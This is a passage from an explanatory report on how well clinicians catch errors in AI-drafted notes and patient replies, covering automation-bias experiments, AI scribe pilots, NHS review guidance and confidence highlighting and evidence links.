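Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the misses the drafts caused. That number matters for deciding whether to use the tool, since the alternative is a doctor's unaided reply, but less for judging review as a safeguard, because the patient receives the same wrong advice whether or not the draft caused the miss.

In the Boston study, the six cancer doctors did answer the patients' questions themselves before they edited GPT-4's answers. Their edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to their own replies. The doctors did not know who or what had written the drafts, and they thought 31% were written by a human, so trust in AI cannot be the whole explanation. Any draft that looks competent may shape what the reviewer thinks the reply should cover. This influence was not all bad, since the doctors often kept explanations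 they seem to have found useful for patients.

Evidence from live use is somewhat more reassuring. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. In the guardrails study, the drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors each, 60% fewer than the average draft. Doctors therefore filter out some bad drafts by ignoring them, but the researchers had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws and miss subtler errors of clinical reasoning.

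### Wrong advice, experience and time pressure

Biro and Ratwani suggest several reasons why doctors missed the errors. Doctors may struggle to think of another diagnosis after reading a plausible one, or read less critically when a draft agrees with what they expected. They may also become less careful as a tool proves reliable, or rely on it because they are overworked. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Other studies have varied the quality of the advice, the doctors' experience or the time available.

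*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the experiment described earlier, compared radiologists at three levels of experience. They had to place each image in a standard category according to how suspicious it looked. When the suggested category was wrong, the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, almost as low as that of the beginners. The very experienced radiologists did better but still got more than half of these images wrong. When the wrong suggestion made a scan seem more worrying than it was, the beginners followed it further than the experts did.

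A more recent simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a larger benefit from experience. It compared 20 trainee radiologists at two levels of training, using written descriptions of breast scans. The odds of automation bias at the higher level were about a tenth of those at the lower level (an odds ratio of 0.09). An effect that large from 20 people needs repeating, as the researchers acknowledge. It is also hard to reconcile with Biro's result, because the participants in that study were all practising doctors and nearly all let errors through.

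Both breast-imaging experiments involved short judgements about a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a task closer to reviewing a written draft. In this trial, mentioned earlier, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

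Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is averaged over six cases, and both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the errors did not affect scores on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points.

Some of that gap could reflect help from the correct advice the comparison group received, rather than harm to the other group. A trial covered by Sánchez suggests that such help can be small. Fifty doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4, and their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently didn't use much of its correct advice. Simple deference to the machine can't explain that result, but a doctor who ignores good suggestions in one case might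 still accept a bad one in the next.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were cancer cells. They did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. In each round, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

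The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for a particular genetic test. On that measure, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, found that 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements (7%) went from right to wrong after wrong advice. Another 29 went from wrong to right. Some of the 38 might have changed even without the AI, because people do not always give the same answer when they judge the same image twice.

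Reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the reversed estimates were further off, by an average of 27.8 percentage points with a time limit and 19.4 without one. Experts also relied more on the AI's figure when they were short of time. There were only 38 reversals across the two conditions, so the difference in average error could easily change in a larger study. Earlier research is also mixed, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied less on automation when time was critical.

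The 7% can't be compared directly with Biro's two thirds, which is the share of errors that the doctors missed. The 7% is a share of all the judgements, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong.

In the pathology experiment, experts who were sure of their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, as did those with longer careers. Experts who felt sure of their answers while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in a finished draft may therefore come from the draft itself.

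These experiments do not show that people generally do worse with AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. Sánchez suggests that AI helped here, and not in the trial of complex diagnoses, because its output was easier to check. A radiologist can look again at a spot the software has marked, while a doctor who reads a fluent diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning to test it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the best-known case of successful review.

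### How review removed most errors from dictated notes

Hospitals used speech recognition long before AI scribes, and one study of dictated notes is often used to argue for human review. O'Kane and colleagues cite it as evidence that review makes a meaningful difference, because the share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors did only a small part of the correcting, so the drop doesn't show that they catch errors far better than Biro found.

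The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers studied 217 notes dictated by 144 doctors at two American health care organisations in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript from the audio and compared all three versions with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's meaning and so affect the patient's care.

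| Version of the note | Errors of any kind | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors. The doctors then removed about half of the significant errors that remained, but only 29% of all remaining errors. These are net figures, since a reviewer can also introduce errors. If the doctors had received the software's text directly and removed half of its significant errors, about 240 would have remained, more than one per note. They might have removed more than half, because the raw text contained many obvious errors, such as "layman will try therapy" for lamotrigine (an epilepsy drug), that the transcriptionists had fixed before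 the doctors saw the notes.

The transcriptionists had several advantages over Biro's doctors. Correcting text was their job, and they did not have to fit it in between patients. They could check a doubtful word by listening to the recording again. They also had no reason to relax, because their notes averaged 38 errors each, while the doctors' notes had about two, most of them trivial.

The study recorded only elapsed time, so how long either group spent reading is unknown. The corrected text usually came back about an hour after the dictation ended, and the doctor usually signed it about a day later. In some cases the delay was months. Doctors were therefore often checking their own dictation against a day-old memory. They also review many AI drafts this way when a clinic runs late.

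Some doctors barely checked the notes they signed. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a conspicuous blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" where the doctor had said "groin mass". But many doctors did edit the text, adding information to 27% of the notes and changing the style of 33%. As in Biro's experiment, people who edited a document could still leave errors in it.

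Two people checking notes for the researchers independently marked up a sample of 33, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them caught were minor, but the result suggests that a single reader rarely finds everything, even with a reference transcript and without the demands of running a clinic.

Dictated notes are also easier to check than an AI scribe's drafts. A recording of a dictation contains almost exactly the words that should appear in the note, so a transcriptionist can compare the two line by line. An AI scribe selects from a conversation and rephrases it, so checking its draft as thoroughly means judging whether each sentence is a fair summary and whether anything important is missing. The 91% is therefore probably optimistic for AI drafts, even with a dedicated reviewer who has the recording.

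Access to the source does seem to help with drafts of other kinds. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published detection rates for humans. Clinicians who read a text alongside its source document found 50.4% of omissions, so they still missed about half. In Biro's experiment, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of omissions and about the same share of factual errors. Twelve radiologists who looked for missing words in reports found 61.8% of them on average, though individuals ranged from 42% to 92%. These studies used different texts and errors, so the gap between 50.4% and Biro's figure doesn't measure how much the source helps.

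### Training, warnings and forced pauses

MedStar Health, where Biro works, plans to warn doctors about these errors when it trains them to use AI for patient messages. The question of whether such warnings help doctors catch more errors remains open, and the Pakistani trial could not settle it because it had no untrained group.

The evidence is better for warnings attached to individual cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw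 these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning than those who did not.

The confidence interval for the benefit runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic lights. Errors also affected half of the recommendations in the trial. In a clinic where nearly all drafts are sound, doctors would see far fewer justified warnings, and might start to ignore warnings if false alarms were common.

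Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people stop and think before they can accept the AI's work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which it failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. But that trial predates AI drafts, and the students were checking their own reasoning.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested mandatory questions on 214 people doing writing tasks with AI. The tool produced a draft and a plan of the steps it had followed. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth answered no questions.

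The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both sets of questions brought no further benefit and may have been counterproductive. The participants were not doctors, and the questions concerned the AI's approach to a task, so the result may not apply to errors such as a wrong dose or an invented exclusion. A version for Leo's nurse might ask which statements in the draft she had heard the mother make. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful than those about assumptions, so institutions that try something similar will need to measure the errors that remain.

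## How doctors edit AI drafts in daily practice

Hospitals that use AI scribes can't easily count the errors their doctors miss, but they can use software to count every word the doctors change. The University of California, Davis, did this during a pilot in July and August 2024, and also asked the doctors what was wrong with the drafts. The 31 volunteers used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

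### What the Davis doctors found wrong

Davis asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts about their own patients, but the typical doctor rated only 11. The survey covered omissions, hallucinations, bias against vulnerable patients, and "accidental inclusions", which were real remarks that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. Doctors scored each problem from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it).

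The doctors reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, accidental inclusions in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they rated at least one error as serious (a score of 4 or 5). One draft recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, the 31 doctors received, over two months, about 400 drafts with a serious error. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to be serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64).

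These are only the errors that doctors noticed. The doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, and nobody compared it with a recording. Doctors in the reply-drafting experiment missed about two thirds of the errors, so the true rates at Davis could be much higher.

The doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, but this figure includes drafts with errors that they scored 0. In one such draft, the scribe had added advice about substance abuse that the doctor never gave. The error may have posed no medical risk, as the doctor judged, but it is a false specific claim, and a later reader could infer from it that the patient had a drug problem.

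### How the edit rate works

The scribe's vendor also measured how much the doctors changed. Its figures amount to this formula:

edit rate = (words added + words replaced + words deleted) ÷ words in the final note

The formula divides by the length of the final note, so the edit rate is not exactly the share of the draft's words that the doctor changed. A doctor who deletes 100 words from a 200-word draft has an edit rate of 100%, even though half the draft is unchanged.

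The formula also gives every word the same weight. The draft about Leo Marsh has 39 words. If the nurse corrects "fifty" to "fifteen", the edit rate is 1 ÷ 39, or 2.6%. If she leaves all the errors in and changes only "Mother attended" to "Mum came in to see me today", the edit rate is 7 ÷ 44, or 16%.

Davis obtained edit rates for 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and the middle half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Doctors left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual doctors' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

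The pilot's ear, nose and throat doctors had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet their median edit rate was 34.4%, the highest of any specialty with data. This suggests that edit rates may have little to do with errors, and that doctors may rewrite a third of a note without thinking anything in it was wrong. However, the figure comes from only three doctors and 21 edited notes, which may not be the ones they rated.

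### What an untouched note means

An untouched note doesn't prove that the doctor failed to read it, because the doctor may have read it and found it correct. Doctors left only 14.9% of notes untouched and had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so they may have read many of the untouched notes and seen nothing to change.

A note that a doctor left unedited may still contain errors. If the 143 unedited notes were no better than the rated drafts, about 46 of them contained an error that a doctor would have reported if asked, and about eight contained a serious one. If doctors left only the good drafts unedited, both numbers could be close to zero. The published results don't show which case is closer to the truth, because Davis had not yet compared the edit rates with the doctors' ratings.

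Taylor recommends watching for changes in the share of notes that doctors leave unedited, as an early sign that they are becoming less vigilant. A rise would justify a closer look, but a more accurate scribe would also cause one. The share also depends on doctors' habits. Some clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, recap the plan aloud at the end of a visit so that the scribe will capture it, which should leave them with less to edit.

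### Why doctors change a draft

For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), a separate study at Irvine, Guo, Hu and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes that clinicians had edited. They sorted the changes into 713 groups of neighbouring sentences, of which 40.0% involved tests or procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses. Changes of terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were less common. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

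This can be consistent with the idea that doctors mostly edit for reasons other than error, because a change to clinical content is not necessarily a correction. For example, a neurologist who changes "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" makes a true statement more precise. The researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were right, so they couldn't tell how many edits removed something false.

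Of the 30 clinicians interviewed, 26 said they edited notes to make them more professional or quicker to read, 25 to add detail for their specialty, and 25 to meet billing, legal or evidential requirements. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. An oncologist had to list far more detail about consent than anyone would say to a patient, because billing rules required it.

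Doctors may also add much more to drafts than they remove. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. They added a median of 50 words per note and deleted nothing from at least half of the notes. Those drafts may have contained no false claims, or the doctors may have added missing information and left false claims in.

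### What a tool can learn from acceptances

Accept-or-reject feedback can come from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or from software that logs what the doctor did with each draft. Doctors may accept a draft because it is true, because it is close enough, or without having read it. They may reject one because it contains a false claim or only because they dislike the tone.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a live trial in which researchers rewrote the instructions for a tool that drafts replies to patients. Doctors then gave the tool fewer thumbs-down but did not use its drafts any more often. In another trial, revised instructions led doctors to accept more drafts. Hu and colleagues list helpfulness, tone and overall quality among that trial's outcomes, but not accuracy, so the increase does not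 show that the drafts contained fewer false claims.

The risk grows if developers tune the tool to produce drafts that reviewers accept. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts each contain one false claim. Ten of the claims are conspicuous, like Leo's exclusion, and reviewers reject 90% of the drafts that contain them. The other ten are inconspicuous, like the fifty days of absence, and reviewers reject only 10% of those drafts. The table compares this tool with three possible successors.

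| Version of the tool | Drafts rejected | Drafts approved with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 10 conspicuous claims, 10 inconspicuous | 10 | 10 |
| No conspicuous claims, 10 inconspicuous | 1 | 9 |
| 10 conspicuous claims, no inconspicuous ones | 9 | 1 |
| No conspicuous claims, 20 inconspicuous | 2 | 18 |

A developer who looked only at rejections would think the last version much better than the original, although it puts nearly twice as many false claims into approved records. They would also see almost no benefit in the third version, which is by far the safest. The numbers are invented, and none of these studies tested whether real tools develop this way. But the problem arises whenever reviewers catch some errors much more often than others, and tuning a tool on their acceptances may make its drafts plausible instead of accurate.

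Guo and colleagues suggest that scribes could learn from a doctor's past edits, under some control, so that the doctor needn't make the same changes every day. This makes sense for abbreviations and layout, but for facts the developer needs to know why the reviewer made the change. A short list of reason codes, such as "untrue", "wrong person", "missing", "too certain" and "wording", would separate corrections from matters of taste. Doctors typically completed the Davis survey in 38 seconds, which suggests that choosing a code need not take long. But they rated far fewer drafts than the hospital asked for, despite repeated reminders, so asking for reasons on a sample of drafts may be more realistic than asking on every one.

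Reason codes still can't reveal errors that the reviewer missed. To find those errors, someone else has to compare a random sample of approved notes, including those approved without edits, with the recordings. If 5% of approved notes contain a serious error, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the checker still has to spot it. Estimating the residual error rate precisely would require a much larger sample.

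### Whether the drafts save time

Careful review takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using the tools. The evidence that they save time is weakest for draft replies to patients. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. The clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them. The time per reply, a little over four minutes, did not change significantly from the weeks before the pilot. But among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after, the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. A draft may make replying feel easier without making it faster, though the study had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the lower score.

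In one of the other trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer replies. In another, doctors used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

A much larger 2026 study from Dartmouth College did not observe any doctors editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and warns that editing may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The paper itself, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), explains that clinicians wrote the replies in those conversations. The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations to train AI models, then tested the models on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

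The researchers estimated the editing work by having an AI judge compare each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and identify what a clinician would have to add or delete. On the public test set, the best commercial model's drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' text matched the clinicians' replies. The researchers combine these figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

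Human replies also scored low, at 0.24, when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Doctors evidently answer the same message in very different ways, so a low-scoring draft may need a lot of rewriting even if nothing in it is false.

Some of the differences matter for safety. The clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux had constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply about adjusting her diet, whereas the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. A draft can leave out the most important question even if every statement in it is true.

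The Dartmouth team left measuring actual editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. The median edit rate at Davis was well below that, perhaps partly because a scribe's draft is based on the assessment and plan the doctor has already spoken aloud, while a tool that drafts replies has to predict them.

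AI scribes have done better at saving doctors time, though not consistently. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 doctors. Doctors given a scribe called Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with doctors who had no scribe. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Doctors in both scribe groups reported "occasionally" seeing clinically significant inaccuracies.

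Doctors who use AI drafts could save time by typing less or by checking less, and measuring time alone cannot distinguish the two. The emergency department study estimated that reading all 248 drafts for review and correction would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. In simulations covered by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. The notes and tasks differed, but a hospital that plans for one quick reading could badly underestimate the time needed for a proper review.

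### The London patient who did not have diabetes

A reviewer can find an error and still fail to keep it out of the record. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening, though he had never had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his records with him.

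The diagnosis came from a summary by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health. Annie summarises documents that arrive at a doctor's practice and suggests codes for the patient's file, so it is not a scribe. The entry dated from around the time the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina caused by heart disease, and did not mention tonsillitis. It also listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines with doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

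Nolan reviewed the records and found that other medical documents contradicted the summary. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, said a staff member had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. Noble called it a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips were "fairly inevitable" if the AI produced completely inaccurate summaries.

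If Noble's account is right, the practice reviewed each item and the reviewer noticed the error, but the false diagnoses still entered the record. Software that compared the draft with the saved version would have found no edits and counted the draft as accepted. A simple safeguard would be to show the reviewer the saved text with the changes marked, so that a missing correction stood out.

The mistake came to light because the false diagnosis triggered a letter and the patient knew he was healthy, but many false claims trigger no letter. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* quotes a 2026 warning from a patients' watchdog that scribe errors may persist "if the patient doesn't catch them".

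### What NHS England asks of reviewers and employers

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* contains the main instructions for reviewers. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported its publication on 2 April 2026. Under the guidance, anyone who uses a scribe must check the notes every time and correct any inaccuracy before the text enters the record, and is accountable for the result. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation. Reviewers should also remove details about other people that do not belong in the patient's record.

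NHS England wants the check done soon enough to allow "a meaningful review", but sets no deadline in hours. It also recommends adding a line to each letter saying that an AI scribe helped to write it and that a professional has reviewed it. The line lets later readers know where the text came from, but it could give them false confidence if the professional only glanced at the letter.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, says employers should appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, train staff and make sure that users approve every output before anyone acts on it. Employers also need to reduce the risk of automation bias and audit clinical documentation regularly. They should collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, so relying on the manufacturer's edit rates would not be enough. NHS organisations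 may also be liable for harm, although there is little case law so far.

Thorough audits also need recordings. Once a professional has signed off a summary, NHS England allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The organisation could use that exception to keep a random sample of recordings for a limited time, which would intrude less on privacy than keeping them all.

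In the second version of its guidance, NHS England expected that scribes which use generative AI to summarise would probably count as medical devices. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement by the technology trade body techUK, reports that the UK's medical device regulator later published different guidance, on 29 July 2026. Under that guidance, scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Clinicians must still verify the output, and NHS boards must assure themselves that oversight and training are adequate. Makers of medical devices have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale. If that duty no longer covers ordinary scribes, employers' own audits become more important.

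## Confidence indicators and evidence links as aids to the reviewer

Confidence indicators and evidence links can help a reviewer catch errors before approving a draft, whereas an audit finds them afterwards. An evidence link leads from a sentence in the draft to the part of the source it is based on. Good indicators and links could have led Leo Marsh's nurse to the fifty days and the exclusion, but they would not have shown her that the peanut allergy was missing.

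### How software marks a draft

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word. Software can store those probabilities and highlight the words that scored low. This takes little extra computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase something. In Leo's draft, the probability is divided among "Mother attended", "Mum came in" and "Seen with mother". The model could still give "fifty" a very high probability, because it was copying the word from a transcript in which the speech recogniser had already replaced "fifteen" with "fifty". Any uncertainty about that word would have appeared in the recogniser's own probabilities.

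A model's text can also include expressions of doubt, such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but". Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, cite research which found that such phrases are common in model output but are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Hedges can also mislead in a professional record, where "possible asthma" normally means that the clinician had doubts. A later reader could not tell that the doubt came from the software.

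Evidence links leave the judgment to the reviewer. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes software that extracts relevant passages from a patient's record, then summarizes them, linking key details to the original documents. With such a link, the nurse could have clicked on the exclusion and seen that the mother was talking about Leo's brother. A link from "fifty days" to the transcript would have shown the same wrong number, unless it also played the audio.

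Finally, a second model can check the finished text. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name developed at Stanford University. The system splits a text about a patient into separate statements and searches the patient's record for up to 50 facts relevant to each one. A language model then compares the statement with those facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason. In one example, an AI-written summary attributed a 77-year-old man's breathing tube to worsening septic shock. VeriFact labelled this "not supported" because the nursing notes recorded that he had the tube for a procedure.

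### When flags help and when they do harm

Confidence percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the text is true. Of 100 sentences marked 90% sure, about 90 should be true. The percentages must also separate false sentences from true ones. If 10 of the 500 sentences in a batch of drafts are false, a tool that marks every sentence 98% sure is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show the reviewer which sentences to check.

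Suppose a better indicator flags 6 of the 10 false sentences. Reviewers catch 90% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the others, because they skim the unflagged text. In total, they catch 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.2 errors. Without flags, they would read everything with equal care and catch 40% of the errors, or 4. If they read only the flagged text, they catch 5.4, which is still more than 4 and takes much less time.

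With a weaker indicator, the same habits leave them worse off than having none:

| False sentences flagged, out of 10 | Errors caught if reviewers skim the rest | Errors caught if reviewers skip the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| No indicator | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In this example, an indicator has to flag at least 29% of the false sentences to be worth having if reviewers skim the unflagged text, and at least 44% if they skip it. These thresholds depend on the invented catch rates. If reviewers kept reading unflagged text as carefully as before, the flags would not make the review worse, but they would not save time either.

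False alarms matter too. If the indicator that finds 6 false sentences also flags 5% of the 490 true ones, reviewers see about 30 flags, and only one in five marks an error. After a while, they might not stay alert enough to catch 90% of the flagged errors.

### Experiments with highlights and hedges

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of highlighting. The researchers asked 30 programmers to correct three pieces of faulty AI-written code, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights. Another had highlights on words and symbols the model had given a low probability. The third had highlights on the parts that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code. The researchers set the two methods to highlight about the same amount of text overall.

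| Highlighting | Average time | Tests the corrected code passed | Highlighted items that programmers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | – |
| Low probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 26% |
| Predicted edits | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 65% |

Programmers were clearly faster when highlights marked predicted edits than when they marked low-probability text, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability text was no more helpful than having no highlights. It often marked the start of a new section or a variable name, where the model had many acceptable choices.

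The better method had an advantage because people had already corrected the exact code it was used on. No tool would have that advantage with a new note about Leo, so a practical version would have to learn from edits to other drafts. In medicine, it would then learn to flag matters of taste as well as errors, since clinicians often edit notes for style, billing or extra detail.

A useful highlight can still miss another error. In one of the code samples, the predicted-edit method highlighted a single "0", and deleting it was enough to pass every test. But the code would still have failed on one unusual input that the tests did not cover, and nothing marked that problem.

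Kim and colleagues tested hedged answers on 404 people recruited online. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants saw an AI search tool's answers, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the tool's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The researchers placed these hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

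The hedges still helped. People in this group answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw the same answers without hedges. They agreed with the tool less often and reported doing their own internet search more often when an answer was hedged (34% of the time, against 23%). Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. Because the hedges carried no information, they probably helped by making people more careful in general.

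That benefit has limits. People without AI answered 74.2% correctly, so the hedges did little more than undo the harm from a tool that was wrong half the time. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the tool. In the traffic-light trial described earlier, the warnings did carry information, and doctors who saw them reasoned better than those who did not. Neither experiment tested people reviewing a draft about someone they had met.

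### Whether people follow the links

An evidence link helps only if the reviewer opens it and reads the source. In Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment, the AI's answers included links, and participants opened at least one for 31% to 35% of questions, depending on the group. Yet they reported basing their answer on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions. One participant said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right.

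Links still seem useful. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, although inconsistencies in an explanation reduced their reliance on wrong ones. The mother's actual words may therefore help a reviewer more than a fluent paragraph on why the draft is correct. The same caution applies to a second model's reasons for its verdicts.

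Physicians used the linked record summaries, which covered patients with heart failure, in a pilot study of chart review, the task of searching a patient's record for information. *Verifiable Summarization* reports that physicians who relied on the summaries often worked more efficiently without becoming less accurate. The pilot provides little evidence about the links themselves because it evaluated the summaries as a whole. The physicians who relied on the summaries may also have differed from those who did not.

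A scribe's links would have to lead to the transcript or recording. If the organisation deletes both as soon as the reviewer approves the note, the links won't work for later readers who might need them. While the links work, the software could record which ones the reviewer opened. An opened link is better evidence of checking than an edit rate, though it doesn't prove that anyone read the passage.

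### How a number changed teachers' marks

Indicators can also affect how people judge text that has not changed. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese-language student paper on online education, with a report from an invented AI detector that put the paper's "AI content" at either 7% or 87%. About half of the teachers also saw four conventional-sounding sentences in red, with wording that suggested a manual check.

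| "AI content" in the report | Average mark without red sentences | Average mark with red sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

Without any highlighting, the paper scored almost 13 marks lower (out of 100) when the report showed 87% instead of 7%. Highlighting sentences in red made little difference alongside the low number, but lowered the score by another 9 marks alongside the high one. Teachers who saw the high number were also more inclined to demand revisions or ask how the student had written the paper.

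Some of the drop is defensible, because a teacher who believes that software wrote a paper has a reason to rate its originality lower. But the rating for logical structure also fell, from 4.5 out of 7 with the low number and no highlighting to 2.9 with the high number and red sentences, even though every group had read the same argument. Suspicion apparently also lowered the ratings of qualities that the detector had not measured.

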